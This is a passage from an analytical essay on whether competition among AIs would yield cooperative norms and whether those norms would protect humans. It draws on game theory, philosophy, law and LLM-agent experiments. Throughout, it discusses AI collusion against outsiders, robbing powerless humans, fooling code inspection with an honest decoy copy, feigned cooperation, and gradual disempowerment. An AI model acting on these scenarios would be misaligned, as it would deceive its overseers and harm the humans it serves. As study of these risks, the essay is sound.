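Power matters because the strong have less to fear from retaliation. If a cheat still gets 3 or more a round after being punished, it has no incentive to cooperate, however many rounds lie ahead. AIs could differ in power far more than people do, since one AI may have a thousand times as much hardware as another. Even so, retaliation fails to deter cheating only if one AI can defy a coalition of all the rest, or if the victims are too weak to add anything to a coalition, as humans might be.

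How much AIs could gain from trade depends on what they want. Humans want many things at different times, so they can usually find something to exchange. Millidge contrasts them with an AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers. Every atom that one gets is lost to the other, and because they never die, they could fight indefinitely. Even these two would gain by agreeing on a border if a war would destroy some of the atoms. They might keep the peace for that reason, but they would have little use for generosity.

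AIs could probably remember bad behaviour indefinitely, whereas people sometimes escape the consequences of what they did sixty years ago because everyone has forgotten. An AI that expects to run for ever also expects no final interaction in which it could cheat without fear of retaliation. But an AI could escape a bad reputation by changing its name, or avoid one by leaving the cheating to a new copy of itself. Others could respond by distrusting all newcomers or by holding every copy of a model responsible for what any of them did.

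Good memories could even make reputation less important. In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Righi and Takács (2018) compared direct and indirect reciprocity in simulated networks. Agents that relied on their own experience of each other won out when their memory was unlimited, but agents that relied on reputation could dominate when such memory was flawed or absent. If AIs with perfect recall behaved in the same way, they might treat old partners well but have no settled norm for strangers, who would be nearly everyone in a population of trillions.

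Communication seems the easiest condition to meet. Millidge expects AIs to send each other their internal representations directly instead of putting their thoughts into words. This would help them settle disputes and agree on rules, but it would be equally useful for conspiring against outsiders.

AIs might also be able to inspect one another's code and watch thoughts as they formed, which could make deceit almost impossible. Cooperation would flourish, but many human values, such as trust and loyalty, would lose their purpose if everyone could see what everyone else was going to do. Millidge thinks this might be a good thing, and he could well be right by every standard except continuity with human values. But rivals may refuse access, and an AI could present an honest copy for inspection while a different one acted on its behalf.

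Merging would change the situation even more. Instead of trading, the paperclip AI and the stapler AI could build a single successor that pursued both their goals, weighted by their bargaining power. Neither would then have a partner to cheat. Millidge expects the old problem to reappear inside the merged mind as what he calls mind cancer, where some part might begin to copy itself at the expense of the whole. The merged mind would need defences against this, and they might work much like the norms between separate AIs.

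Finally, a rule against stealing spares people from calculating each time whether they would gain from theft. An AI with enough computing power could do the calculation in every case and defect exactly when it would gain. Such AIs might still cooperate, perhaps always, and their world might look civilised, but Millidge says they would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason to think that no AI could do this calculation exactly. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and real life is far more open-ended than chess. Any intelligent system therefore has to ignore most possibilities, and it needs something like values to choose which ones to consider. The problem would be even harder if rival AIs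 were also calculating.

This makes perfect calculation implausible, but an agent can abandon a norm without it. Chess programs beat every human without examining all possible sequences of moves. A driver of ordinary intelligence who normally keeps to the speed limit soon learns where there are no cameras. If an AI is honest only because honesty usually benefits it, it can abandon the norm once it notices a single case where lying is safe.

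### Strategic cooperation and care

The main objection to Millidge's argument is that strategic cooperation is not the same as care. Mercenaries might defend a city reliably for thirty years out of loyalty or because the city pays on time, and their motive may not become clear until the enemy offers them more money.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma explains why mercenaries who want to be hired again keep their agreements. Each player considers only its own welfare, whereas human friends value each other for their own sake and often help when they have nothing to gain. Even if Millidge is right about trade and coalitions among AIs, their alliances might contain no friendship. A world made up entirely of corporations could have contracts, good reputations and reliable partners, but few people would think it worth preserving for the corporations' sake.

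One reply is that real care also has a strategic origin. Affection evolved because it helped our ancestors, but a mother who gets up at night for her child isn't calculating her reproductive success. Selection acts on behaviour, and sincere feeling may be the simplest way to produce the behaviour reliably.

Another reply is that sincerity is advantageous. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) argues that people trust someone more if he does good without examining how much he will have to sacrifice, because they can rely on him when the sacrifice is large. Evolution can therefore favour agents that don't look. Suppose an ally is worth 1 to its partner in an ordinary year, but one year in ten brings a crisis, in which a deserted partner loses 20. An ally that deserts in every crisis is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 a year on average. Nobody who understood this would accept it,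 even though it keeps its word nine years out of ten. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) finds that ignoring the payoffs can make an agent a more attractive partner even without repeated play.

Uncertainty about being observed may also favour unconditional decency. *Why humans might help strangers* explains that being seen to be unhelpful may harm a creature more than helping when nobody is watching does. If there is even a slight chance of being observed, selection may favour creatures that behave as though they are usually being watched.

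These replies are convincing about human evolution but less so about AIs. Humans had to prove their sincerity to partners who couldn't see inside their heads, and strong emotions that are hard to fake were one way to do that. An AI that could show others its code might instead prove its loyalty by displaying a rule against deserting them, with no feeling behind it. Its partners would be just as safe, but the rule would protect only those it covered. AIs that could hide their workings would have an incentive to appear to cooperate without looking at what they could gain by defecting, while secretly looking. If uncertainty were rare, AIs would also have less reason to behave decently just in case.

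So competition could well produce AIs that keep their commitments even when they would gain from breaking them. It is much more doubtful that it would produce AIs that care about anyone. This difference matters little by the standard of continuity, as long as the commitments hold, but it could matter a great deal by the reflective standard.

### The darker side of natural selection

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026, agrees with Millidge that values come from selection but draws almost the opposite lesson. It describes an animal's values as internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a possibly poisonous berry before the berry can kill it. Over billions of years, organisms have accumulated a vast number of such mechanisms, from pain to a sense of fairness, and these often conflict.

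On this account, natural selection basically promotes selfishness. Animals that had to compete for resources evolved a drive to acquire them and keep them from others, which is why social animals have pecking orders and human history is full of coups. Like Boudry and Friederich, the paper points out that people select language models for usefulness instead. It therefore expects the models to be submissive and, at worst, to flatter people who need to hear the truth. It says they acquired preferences from human text and feedback, but no values rooted in a need to stay alive.

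The paper ends by warning that if AIs were selected for their ability to grow and reproduce, independently of their usefulness to humans, they could evolve values that conflict with ours and, for instance, compete with us for electricity. It therefore advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate. Withholding that power would also prevent the struggle that Millidge thinks might teach them to cooperate.

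The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Human evolution produced both devotion within groups and war between them, and the wars may partly explain the devotion. AIs that went through a similar struggle might also acquire both traits. Anyone who hopes competition will make AIs devoted to their groups would have to explain how to keep it from also making them warlike.

The paper argues that present language models feel nothing, because nothing that happens in a conversation threatens or supports their existence. If it is right, an AI would need something of its own to lose before it could care about anyone in the full sense, with feelings, and that would also make it more likely to become a rival. The argument is far from settled, since nobody has shown that feeling requires a body that must keep itself alive.

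### A market for AIs that cannot cheat

Hendrycks expected AIs with strict rules to lose because they have fewer options. But this restriction can be an advantage if other agents can see it and respond to it. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (November 2026), Ao and Wu examine whether this advantage would be enough to keep moral AIs in use.

In the model, people meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once, through AIs that act for them. Some people are selfish and care only about their payoff. Others are conditional cooperators, who also get satisfaction when both sides cooperate. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Before playing, each person chooses between a moral AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. Both cost nothing to use, and each player sees which one the other has chosen. "Moral" refers only to the restriction, so the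 AI need not have any desires.

Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They give conditional cooperators a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, making it worth 6 to them. Without AIs, a conditional cooperator who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q* expects 6*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting, so she cooperates only if *q* is at least a half. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, they all defect out of distrust, and everyone gets 1.

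The moral AI can overcome this distrust because it is unable to defect, and a conditional cooperator who sees this will cooperate with it. Using one therefore turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation when the other person is a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, but it also lets every selfish person the user meets exploit her. If nobody else has a moral AI yet, it is worth choosing when conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, instead of the half otherwise needed to get cooperation started.

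Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because they do better by exploiting those who do. Preferences then evolve slowly, and the type that earns more becomes more common. The bonus doesn't count as earnings, since it is only a feeling. The following figures come from putting the illustrative payoffs into Ao and Wu's formulas.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average earnings | Earnings of selfish people |
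|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first both types earn more than the 1 they would get without moral AI. But selfish people gain more, so conditional cooperators become rarer, and fewer of those who remain find the moral AI worthwhile. This continues until conditional cooperators are down to a sixth of the population and nobody uses the moral AI. Everyone then defects again, and there are fewer conditional cooperators than before. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40 per cent, because both types would always have defected and so earned the same.

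Small imperfections do not prevent this outcome, but they change where it stops. If people could see each other's choice of AI only half the time, moral AI would disappear once conditional cooperators fell to a third of the population, so more conditional cooperators would remain. If a moral AI failed to bind its user one time in ten, it would be slightly more attractive to use, and selection would continue until conditional cooperators made up only about 15.5 per cent of the population.

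A right to refuse makes a larger difference. If people can see each other's AI and decline to play, there is an equilibrium (a situation where nobody gains by changing strategy alone) in which everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people then choose moral AI, because otherwise they would have no partners. Everyone earns 3, and selection no longer works against conditional cooperators. But the model also has equilibria in which selfish people still do better, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium a society would reach.

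In this model, human preferences evolve and the AIs only follow demand. Those preferences may change much more slowly than the market for AIs, and if so, moral AI could last a long time before it undermined itself. The model also leaves out repeated meetings and reputation, which are the main reasons to expect cooperation to survive competition. Its moral AI is unusually naive, since it cooperates even with someone it can see is free to cheat. Ao and Wu mention earlier game theory work on programs that read each other's instructions before they act. Such programs can sustain cooperation even in a single encounter by cooperating only with programs that will do the same.

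The result is therefore unfavourable mainly to AIs that must cooperate with everyone. An AI that never cheats, but refuses to deal with those that might, could do much better. Its prospects would still depend on how many others followed the same policy. A firm whose AI refused to deal with any unconstrained AI would lose very little trade if such AIs were rare, but would have almost nobody left to trade with if nearly everyone used them.

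## Whether the norms among AIs would protect humans

Competition might lead AIs to treat each other well if they had roughly equal power and could punish bad behaviour, but it would not necessarily lead them to treat humans well. AIs that refused to deal with cheats could build an honest and peaceful society in which robbing a human did not count as cheating. People have often kept excellent norms that applied only within their own group. The citizens of ancient Athens gave one another free speech and trial by jury while owning slaves. Groups of present-day AI agents have also cooperated with each other in harming outsiders.

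### Creatures too weak to be owed justice

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us, or make us feel their resentment however badly we treated them. Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could not own anything, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. In his view, people have rules of justice because the rules are useful, and the strong would gain nothing by applying them to creatures who could never hurt them.

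Hume thought the strong should treat the weak gently, but his examples show how little gentleness alone can protect them. Animals, he says, are plainly in this position with us. Europeans imagined themselves equally superior to the native peoples they colonised, and abandoned the restraints of humanity as well as justice. Women did better, in his account. Men in many countries denied them all property and could keep doing so while they stayed united, but women were commonly able to break up the alliance. If humans become the weaker species, they may also do better when the strong are divided, which would count in favour of having many AIs.

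David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, he starts with people who care only about their own interests. They can produce more together than apart, but each is tempted to cheat while the others keep the agreement. He argues that it is therefore rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others who do the same, and that morality consists of the rules such people would agree on.

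In a later version of his theory, Gauthier measured each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could have gained, and chose the arrangement that makes the smallest proportion as large as possible. If an AI could gain at most 1,000 from working with a person, and the person at most 10, each might get half of its maximum, which is 500 for the AI and 5 for the person. If the AI could do just as well alone, there would be no gain to divide and no reason to bargain. To have a place in the agreement, a party must be able to contribute something, or at least to threaten the stability of the whole. Ordinary people have usually been able to do both, by working and by going on strike, but humans surrounded by much more capable AIs might not be able to do either.

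### Replies on behalf of the powerless

Gauthier's theory seems to leave out animals and some severely disabled people, and philosophers worried about this long before anyone raised the problem for AI. Lawrence Becker replied that many disabled people can contribute if they are given accommodation or rehabilitation, so everyone gains from providing it. AIs might enhance humans for the same reason, but only if an enhanced human were worth more to them than anything else they could build with the same resources.

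Becker proposed a kind of mutual insurance for those who can't contribute. An AI has some reason to want this, because newer models may soon make it obsolete. Suppose that a rule protecting the weak makes each strong agent worse off by 1 unit a year and each weak one better off by 50. Any AI with more than about a 2 per cent chance of becoming weak would then gain from the rule on average. However, it would gain even more from a less burdensome rule that protected only weak AIs, since it can't become human.

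Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued instead that agreements depend on trust, and that people who rely on others for care contribute to a climate of trust by being willing to trust. This could matter a good deal among AIs, because an AI that robs a helpless human shows its partners what it might do to them if it became strong enough. But this evidence would be less useful to AIs that could read each other's code, since they might find that an AI was ruthless towards humans but perfectly reliable towards other AIs.

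Andrew Cohen described a more indirect way for agreements to protect those who can neither bargain nor retaliate. Suppose that Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises the moral standing of his dog, Rosko. If she accepts, she has duties to Rosko himself. Humans could be protected in the same way in a society of AIs, provided that enough of the AIs cared about them. Cohen (2016) argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that contractarian theories can require decent treatment for many animals while allowing that some beings have more moral standing than others. Julia Tanner objected that this makes Rosko's protection depend on what Bob happens to like. People who agree to protect dogs may still eat pigs, and they may stop protecting dogs when it is inconvenient.

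One can also reject Gauthier's starting point of mutual advantage. Contractualist theories, described in another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead base agreement among people on their equal moral status, so a person does not lose any claims by becoming powerless. This may well be a better account of what AIs ought to do, but it doesn't help predict what they would do unless somebody has first made them care about moral status.

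### A partner who cannot retaliate

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an AI that cheats an equal gets 5 points once but only 1 point a round afterwards, because its victim never cooperates again. A powerless human can't retaliate this way, so the AI can get 5 points in every round by cheating, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Cheating the human therefore gains the AI more than cooperating does, whatever the chance *w* of another round.

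| Chance of another round | Cooperating | Cheating an equal | Taking from a powerless partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 50 |
| 99% | 300 | 104 | 500 |

A longer future gives AIs more reason to be honest with each other, but it also increases what they gain by exploiting someone who can't fight back. An AI might hold back if taking 5 would ruin its victim, since it would then get 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation would be worth more whenever *w* was above 40 per cent. But the AI would be sparing the human only to keep taking from them, as a farmer does with livestock, and it would do better still by taking 4 a round and leaving the human just enough to carry on.

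Third parties can restore the protection that the human can't provide. Suppose that the AI also trades with *n* other AIs, earning 3 a round from each, and that all of them stop cooperating with it once it has taken from a human. It gains 2 extra a round from the human but, from the next round onwards, loses 2 a round on each of the others. Leaving the human alone is at least as good if

*w* ≥ 1/*n*.

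One such partner is never enough, because its retaliation only just cancels the gain and comes a round later, if there is another round. Two partners are enough if the chance of another round is 50 per cent, and ten are enough if it is 10 per cent. More partners are needed if there is more to steal. If taking from humans brought in an extra 100 a round, more than fifty would have to retaliate.

Punishing the thief also hurts the AIs that do it. Each AI that shuns the thief earns 1 a round from it instead of 3, and does so on behalf of a stranger who can't return the favour. The other AIs could solve this by also shunning anyone who goes on trading with the thief. An AI that stood to lose ten partners by trading with the thief would stop. Such a system can keep itself going even if no AI in it cares about humans.

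But third-party punishment can enforce almost any rule. AIs could punish other AIs for dealing fairly with humans, as states in the American South punished white people who broke segregation laws. They could also have no rule about how to treat humans, which would spare them the effort of enforcing one. So third-party punishment could sustain a norm that protects humans, but AIs would need some other reason to adopt it. They might want to keep trading with humans, need a law too general to exclude humans, or care about humans.

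### Trade

Humans would have something to trade even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or do 50 repairs, while a human can produce a tenth of a design or do one repair. In the time the AI takes to do one repair, it could produce two designs. If it gives the human one design for each repair, it saves a design each time, and the human gets ten times as many designs as he could have produced himself. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it guarantees gains from trade as long as the two sides' relative abilities differ and trading itself takes few enough resources.

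Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI can do 50 repairs in the time a human takes to do one, nobody will pay the human more than a fiftieth of what an AI charges for the same time. If an AI hour costs $10, the most a human can earn at this work is 20 cents an hour, and that limit halves each time the cost of running AIs halves. The price of food might rise at the same time if AIs competed for farmland to use for solar panels. Horses never lost their comparative advantage at pulling carts, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because feeding a horse had come to cost more than its work was worth.

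One possible advantage for humans is that they use little energy. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* calculates that AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, needed more than 164,000 watts for its computing hardware, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. That advantage may not last, because in 2017 AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none while running on a single machine with four specialised chips.

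A more hopeful comparison is with bees, which people have good reason to protect because they pollinate crops and would be hard to replace. Humans would need to offer AIs something equally hard to replace, and nobody has a good idea of what it would be. Usefulness can also be dangerous. In the worst case that *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* considers, AIs enslave humans while they still need them and later let them die of famine or disease. (It nevertheless concludes that having many AIs would probably be safer for humans than having one.)

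Trade would therefore protect humans mainly during the transition, while AIs still needed their work. It would protect them even less under a singleton, which could take whatever work or land it wanted without paying.

### Property law

People who cannot earn a living may still be able to live on what they own. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans kept only 1 per cent of it, they would have ten times today's total wealth. For everyone to live on this, humans would have to share it reasonably fairly, and somebody would have to enforce their claim to it. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, by the organiser of the July 2025 workshop where Carlsmith spoke, says that the best plan still seems to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

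In a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson gave a reason to hope that the norms among AIs would protect humans. AIs would need law to keep the peace and do business among themselves. If the same law covered human property, an AI that robbed humans would weaken the law that protected its own property. Similarly, one reason societies today do not kill retired people and take their savings is that nobody's savings would be safe afterwards.

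In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. As long as humans can switch AIs off or change them at will, each side may have a reason to strike first. If AIs had these rights, they and humans could make many small bargains, and both would lose the benefit of future bargains if they went to war. The proposal is most convincing while humans still have enough to offer AIs. After that, it depends on whether AIs keep respecting humans' contracts and property when they no longer need humans to respect theirs.

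Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, reply that AIs could agree on norms that leave humans out. They argue that AIs clever enough to run an economy can write a law that protects one AI's property from another but does not protect human property.

History mostly supports the reply. English commercial law flourished for centuries while most married women could own little in their own name, and American courts enforced contracts for the sale of slaves. The political theorist Carole Pateman argued that women's exclusion rested on a kind of agreement among men to dominate them, and the philosopher Charles Mills argued that racial exclusion rested on a similar agreement among white people to dominate everyone else. In both cases, the parties to the agreement could still have secure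 rights against each other.

Hanson's argument is stronger if no obvious line separates the agents who might be robbed from the rest. Imagine a hundred agents ranked by power. If the top ninety-nine rob the weakest, the next weakest has to fear that its own turn will come, so it has a reason to oppose the first robbery. But if the weakest agent is human and all the others are AIs, the AIs can agree to stop after robbing the human, and every AI can see why the agreement would hold. This would be harder if AIs and humans held shares in the same companies, or if some AIs made their living managing property for human clients, because many AIs would then lose money when humans were robbed.

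Even a law that includes humans may be set aside in an emergency. Hume observes that governments open private granaries without the owners' consent when food is short, and that in a real famine nobody would call it unjust to divide the bread by force. A population of AIs that had made so many copies of itself that it became poor might see human-owned land the same way, and could legally pass a tax that no human could afford.

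A singleton does not need property law to protect itself, since it has no equal that could rob it. Humans would keep their property under a singleton only if it wanted them to. The argument from law, whatever its strength, therefore supports having many AIs.

### Concern that training has instilled

If trade and law both depend on AIs needing something, it would be safer for AIs to care about humans for their own sake. Developers can try to train AIs to care in this way. At the workshop, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt proposed flooding the internet with high-quality examples of AIs acting on good values, so that models trained on the text would be better aligned by default. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* compares this to reading moral fables to children.

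If there are many AIs, a minority that cares about humans could protect them against a majority that is merely indifferent, provided that the majority wants to trade with the minority and the minority makes protecting humans a condition of trade. In the shunning example, two concerned partners would be enough to deter an AI that had little to gain from taking, if it expected to go on trading with them for long. Similarly, in Cohen's argument about Rosko, Jane does not have to like dogs as long as she wants Bob's agreement.

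The minority might not insist for long. Susan Dimock worried that among Gauthier's bargainers, those who care about others can be exploited through their concern, as women often have been. Similarly, an AI that wanted to protect humans might accept a very bad bargain rather than see them harmed, and the other side would know it. Competition could also weaken this concern over many generations of AIs, as it could any norm that slows growth.

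Tanner's objection applies too, because AIs might care only about certain humans. A company would want its AI to care about its customers, and an army about its own soldiers. The resulting protection might cover most people in rich countries and hardly anyone else. AIs could also care about humans the way people care about pandas, wanting the species to survive without minding much what happens to each one.

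A singleton would need this concern more than any other AI, because nothing else would restrain it. If its training failed to instil that concern, no other AI could insist that it treat humans better.

### Living with much stronger beings

Richard Ngo, another speaker at the workshop, argued that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence, whatever anyone does. He therefore suggested aiming for "healthy asymmetric" relations instead of equality. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also reports that his model is the relation between parent and child.

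Beings of unequal power can live together decently. Hume thought justice applied only among equals, which left weaker creatures dependent on their masters' mercy, but children have a position in between. Parents may make decisions for a child but must make them for the child's benefit. Similarly, the law lets trustees control someone else's money but forbids them to spend it on themselves.

However, some of the things that make childhood fairly safe would be missing from the relationship between humans and AIs. Evolution made parents love their children, whereas an AI would have to get its concern for humans from training. Relatives, teachers and courts can step in when parents are cruel. Children also grow up, and a parent who treats them badly may one day depend on them, but AIs might never come to depend on humans in this way. Humans may be more like elderly parents whose grown children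 manage their affairs. That arrangement often goes well, but it gives the children many chances to steal.

With many AIs, one could act as humans' guardian and others could audit it, provided they did not collude with it. A singleton would be a guardian that nobody could remove. It could still teach humans to make more of their own decisions, or hold back where they could manage alone, but only if it saw this as part of its task.

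### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could lose control of the future even if no AI robbed them or wanted power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and religions need people to pass them on. If AIs took over these roles one by one, the institutions would have less reason to give people what they want.

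For example, a delivery company might replace its dispatchers with AI because a competitor had already done so. The dispatchers would spend less and pay less tax, and the government would depend more on companies that ran AIs. When those companies asked for cheap electricity, the government might give data centres priority over new houses. People who could not find a house would have fewer ways to object, because people without jobs cannot exert pressure by striking. Every step would be legal, and the AIs would be doing what their owners asked.

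*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar case, using "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money. It argues that AI that replaces labour would reduce society's incentives to care about humans, while making those who already have power more effective and harder to dislodge. The essay's main concern is that people as a whole would matter less, rather than that some would be much richer than others.

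Rapid technological change would make all of this harder to stop, because people would not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the past hundred years of technological change happen to people who are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have little time to notice that an institution no longer served them, and even less to reform it.

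Critics of the gradual story ask why people would let it happen if their AIs were aligned. Everyone could have an adviser cleverer than any lobbyist to warn them of the danger and help them organise against it. This is a serious objection, but good advice does not remove the incentive to compete. The delivery company's adviser may foresee the whole process and still tell the company to replace its dispatchers, because it will go bankrupt otherwise. The advisers would have to help their clients make and enforce an agreement, which is harder than warning them.

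A different objection is that somebody would still own the companies. If the owners were human and their AIs obeyed them, humanity would still have control, although most people would have lost theirs. The owners would have to keep understanding what their AIs did while competing with each other. Norway shows that a government can live partly on oil money and still look after its citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and police its streets.

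A singleton with good values could stop this process by forbidding the competition that drives it. A world government run by humans might not be safe from the process. If AIs did all its work and provided all its revenue, that government too could gradually stop responding to people's wishes, and people would have no rival government to compare it with.

### When states stop needing their citizens

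Competition between states has sometimes had this effect already. In work with Allan Dafoe, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competitive pressure can force states to treat their own citizens badly. At the workshop, he spoke about the history of "technologically provoked welfare erosion", in which a new technology creates this pressure. A ruler who would rather look after the population may be unable to if a neighbour spends the same money on weapons.

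The pressure can also work in the opposite direction. During the Boer War, the British army had to turn away many volunteers because of their poor health. The alarm helped bring in school meals in 1906 and medical inspections for schoolchildren in 1907. Military rivalry improved children's health because the army needed fit men. A state that fought with drones and built them in automated factories would be under the same pressure to win, but would no longer need healthy recruits.

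Liam Patell of GovAI, a research institute, answered MacInnes in the next talk. Using evolutionary game theory, he argued that when there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. This could work as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments value their citizens' welfare, but either could gain a military lead by cutting welfare while the other did not. With the same payoffs as before, the threat that the other will respond with a permanent cut keeps each government from cutting welfare, as long as the chance of another round is at least a half.

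But two governments that have both started cutting welfare can also keep doing so, since neither gains by stopping alone. Retaliation comes too late if one round's lead is enough to win a war. When there are many states, retaliation also can't be aimed only at the one that cheated, because a government that cuts welfare in response becomes a threat to neighbours that had kept their word. And maintaining welfare together is worth 3 a round only if governments care about their citizens or need them. A singleton would have no military reason either to neglect its people or to feed them.

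## What populations of current AI agents have done

Game theory and human history give only indirect evidence of how AIs would treat each other and the people around them. Since 2024, researchers have also put groups of language-model agents into shared situations and measured what they do. Each agent is a copy of a language model with its own instructions and some record of what has happened to it. To interpret a result, it helps to know where the agents' norms came from, whether anything in the experiment selected for or against those norms, and whether the agents could have harmed anyone outside the group.

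### The early experiments

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a giving game. Each agent started with 10 units and was told to finish with as many as possible. In each of twelve rounds the agents met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give the other any part of what it had, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so the only selfish reason to give was reputation. Donors could see what their partner had given in the previous round, what that partner's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The richer half survived to the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations.

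Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, while societies of GPT-4o agents became slightly less generous in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then crashed. Claude's societies succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Small initial differences may therefore determine whether a society becomes generous, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold. When donors could also pay to destroy some of a partner's resources, Claude's societies did even better. Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up poorer.

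It is hard to say whether the generosity evolved or came from training. The experiment included selection, and Claude's later strategies contained detailed rules, which the researchers had not supplied, for giving less to stingy agents. But all three models faced the same game and the same selection, so training must explain much of the difference in their results. Vallinder and Hughes also noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Generosity could have spread that way even if selection did not favour it. The game had no outsiders whom the agents' cooperation could harm.

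*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested restraint in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running the same model shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain it, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between the agents was key to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the agents may have failed because they could not predict the long-term effects of what they took. The researchers therefore tried telling them how much everyone could take before the resource shrank. If poor foresight was the problem, the collapses are weak evidence that the models were greedy. GovSim had no selection and no outsiders either.

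In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether a population of agents could develop a norm that no agent had at the start. Pairs of agents had to choose the same name for something. Each agent knew only about its own past meetings, but the whole population settled on one name. Populations also developed preferences for particular names when agents tested alone had none, and a committed minority could make the rest switch.

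Critics objected that the models might have read about such games in training and reproduced the known outcome. The researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) grants that more work is needed, but points to preliminary results on how populations of models differ from single ones. Even if the critics are wrong, a name is the easiest kind of convention to maintain because, as with driving on the left, nobody gains by breaking it. The result is therefore little evidence about rules that agents are tempted to break.

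### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

Newer models generally lean towards cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on four of these models, from three companies. The models wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and these strategies then competed in simulated evolving populations. A bias towards cooperation appeared in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

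*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines what such cooperation consists of, using 3,950 games played by five current models, each from a different company: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

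Players who each pay an equal share of 20 units finish with 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to finish with 40(1 − *p*), which is 36 when the risk *p* is 10 per cent and 4 when it is 90 per cent. A group that wants to do well on average should therefore pay when the risk is high and keep its money when the risk is low. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

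Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every level of risk above zero. An extremely cautious player might do the same, but four of the five (a slightly different four) also paid when there was no risk, which cost them money and helped nobody. When the researchers asked them separately, several models correctly identified which choice was worth more at each level of risk, but they still paid about the same amount.

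This looks more like an inherited habit of contributing one's share than a calculation of what is profitable. Training may have instilled it, or the models may choose an equal split because it is the most obvious option; Huynh and colleagues measured choices and did not establish the cause. A habit that ignores incentives could be reassuring, because it might persist when cooperation stops being profitable. But a change to the prompt easily removed part of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed about 20 units at zero risk under the original prompt and almost nothing once the prompt stated that only their own final payoff mattered. Owners may therefore sometimes be able to make an agent selfish by adding a single sentence to its prompt.

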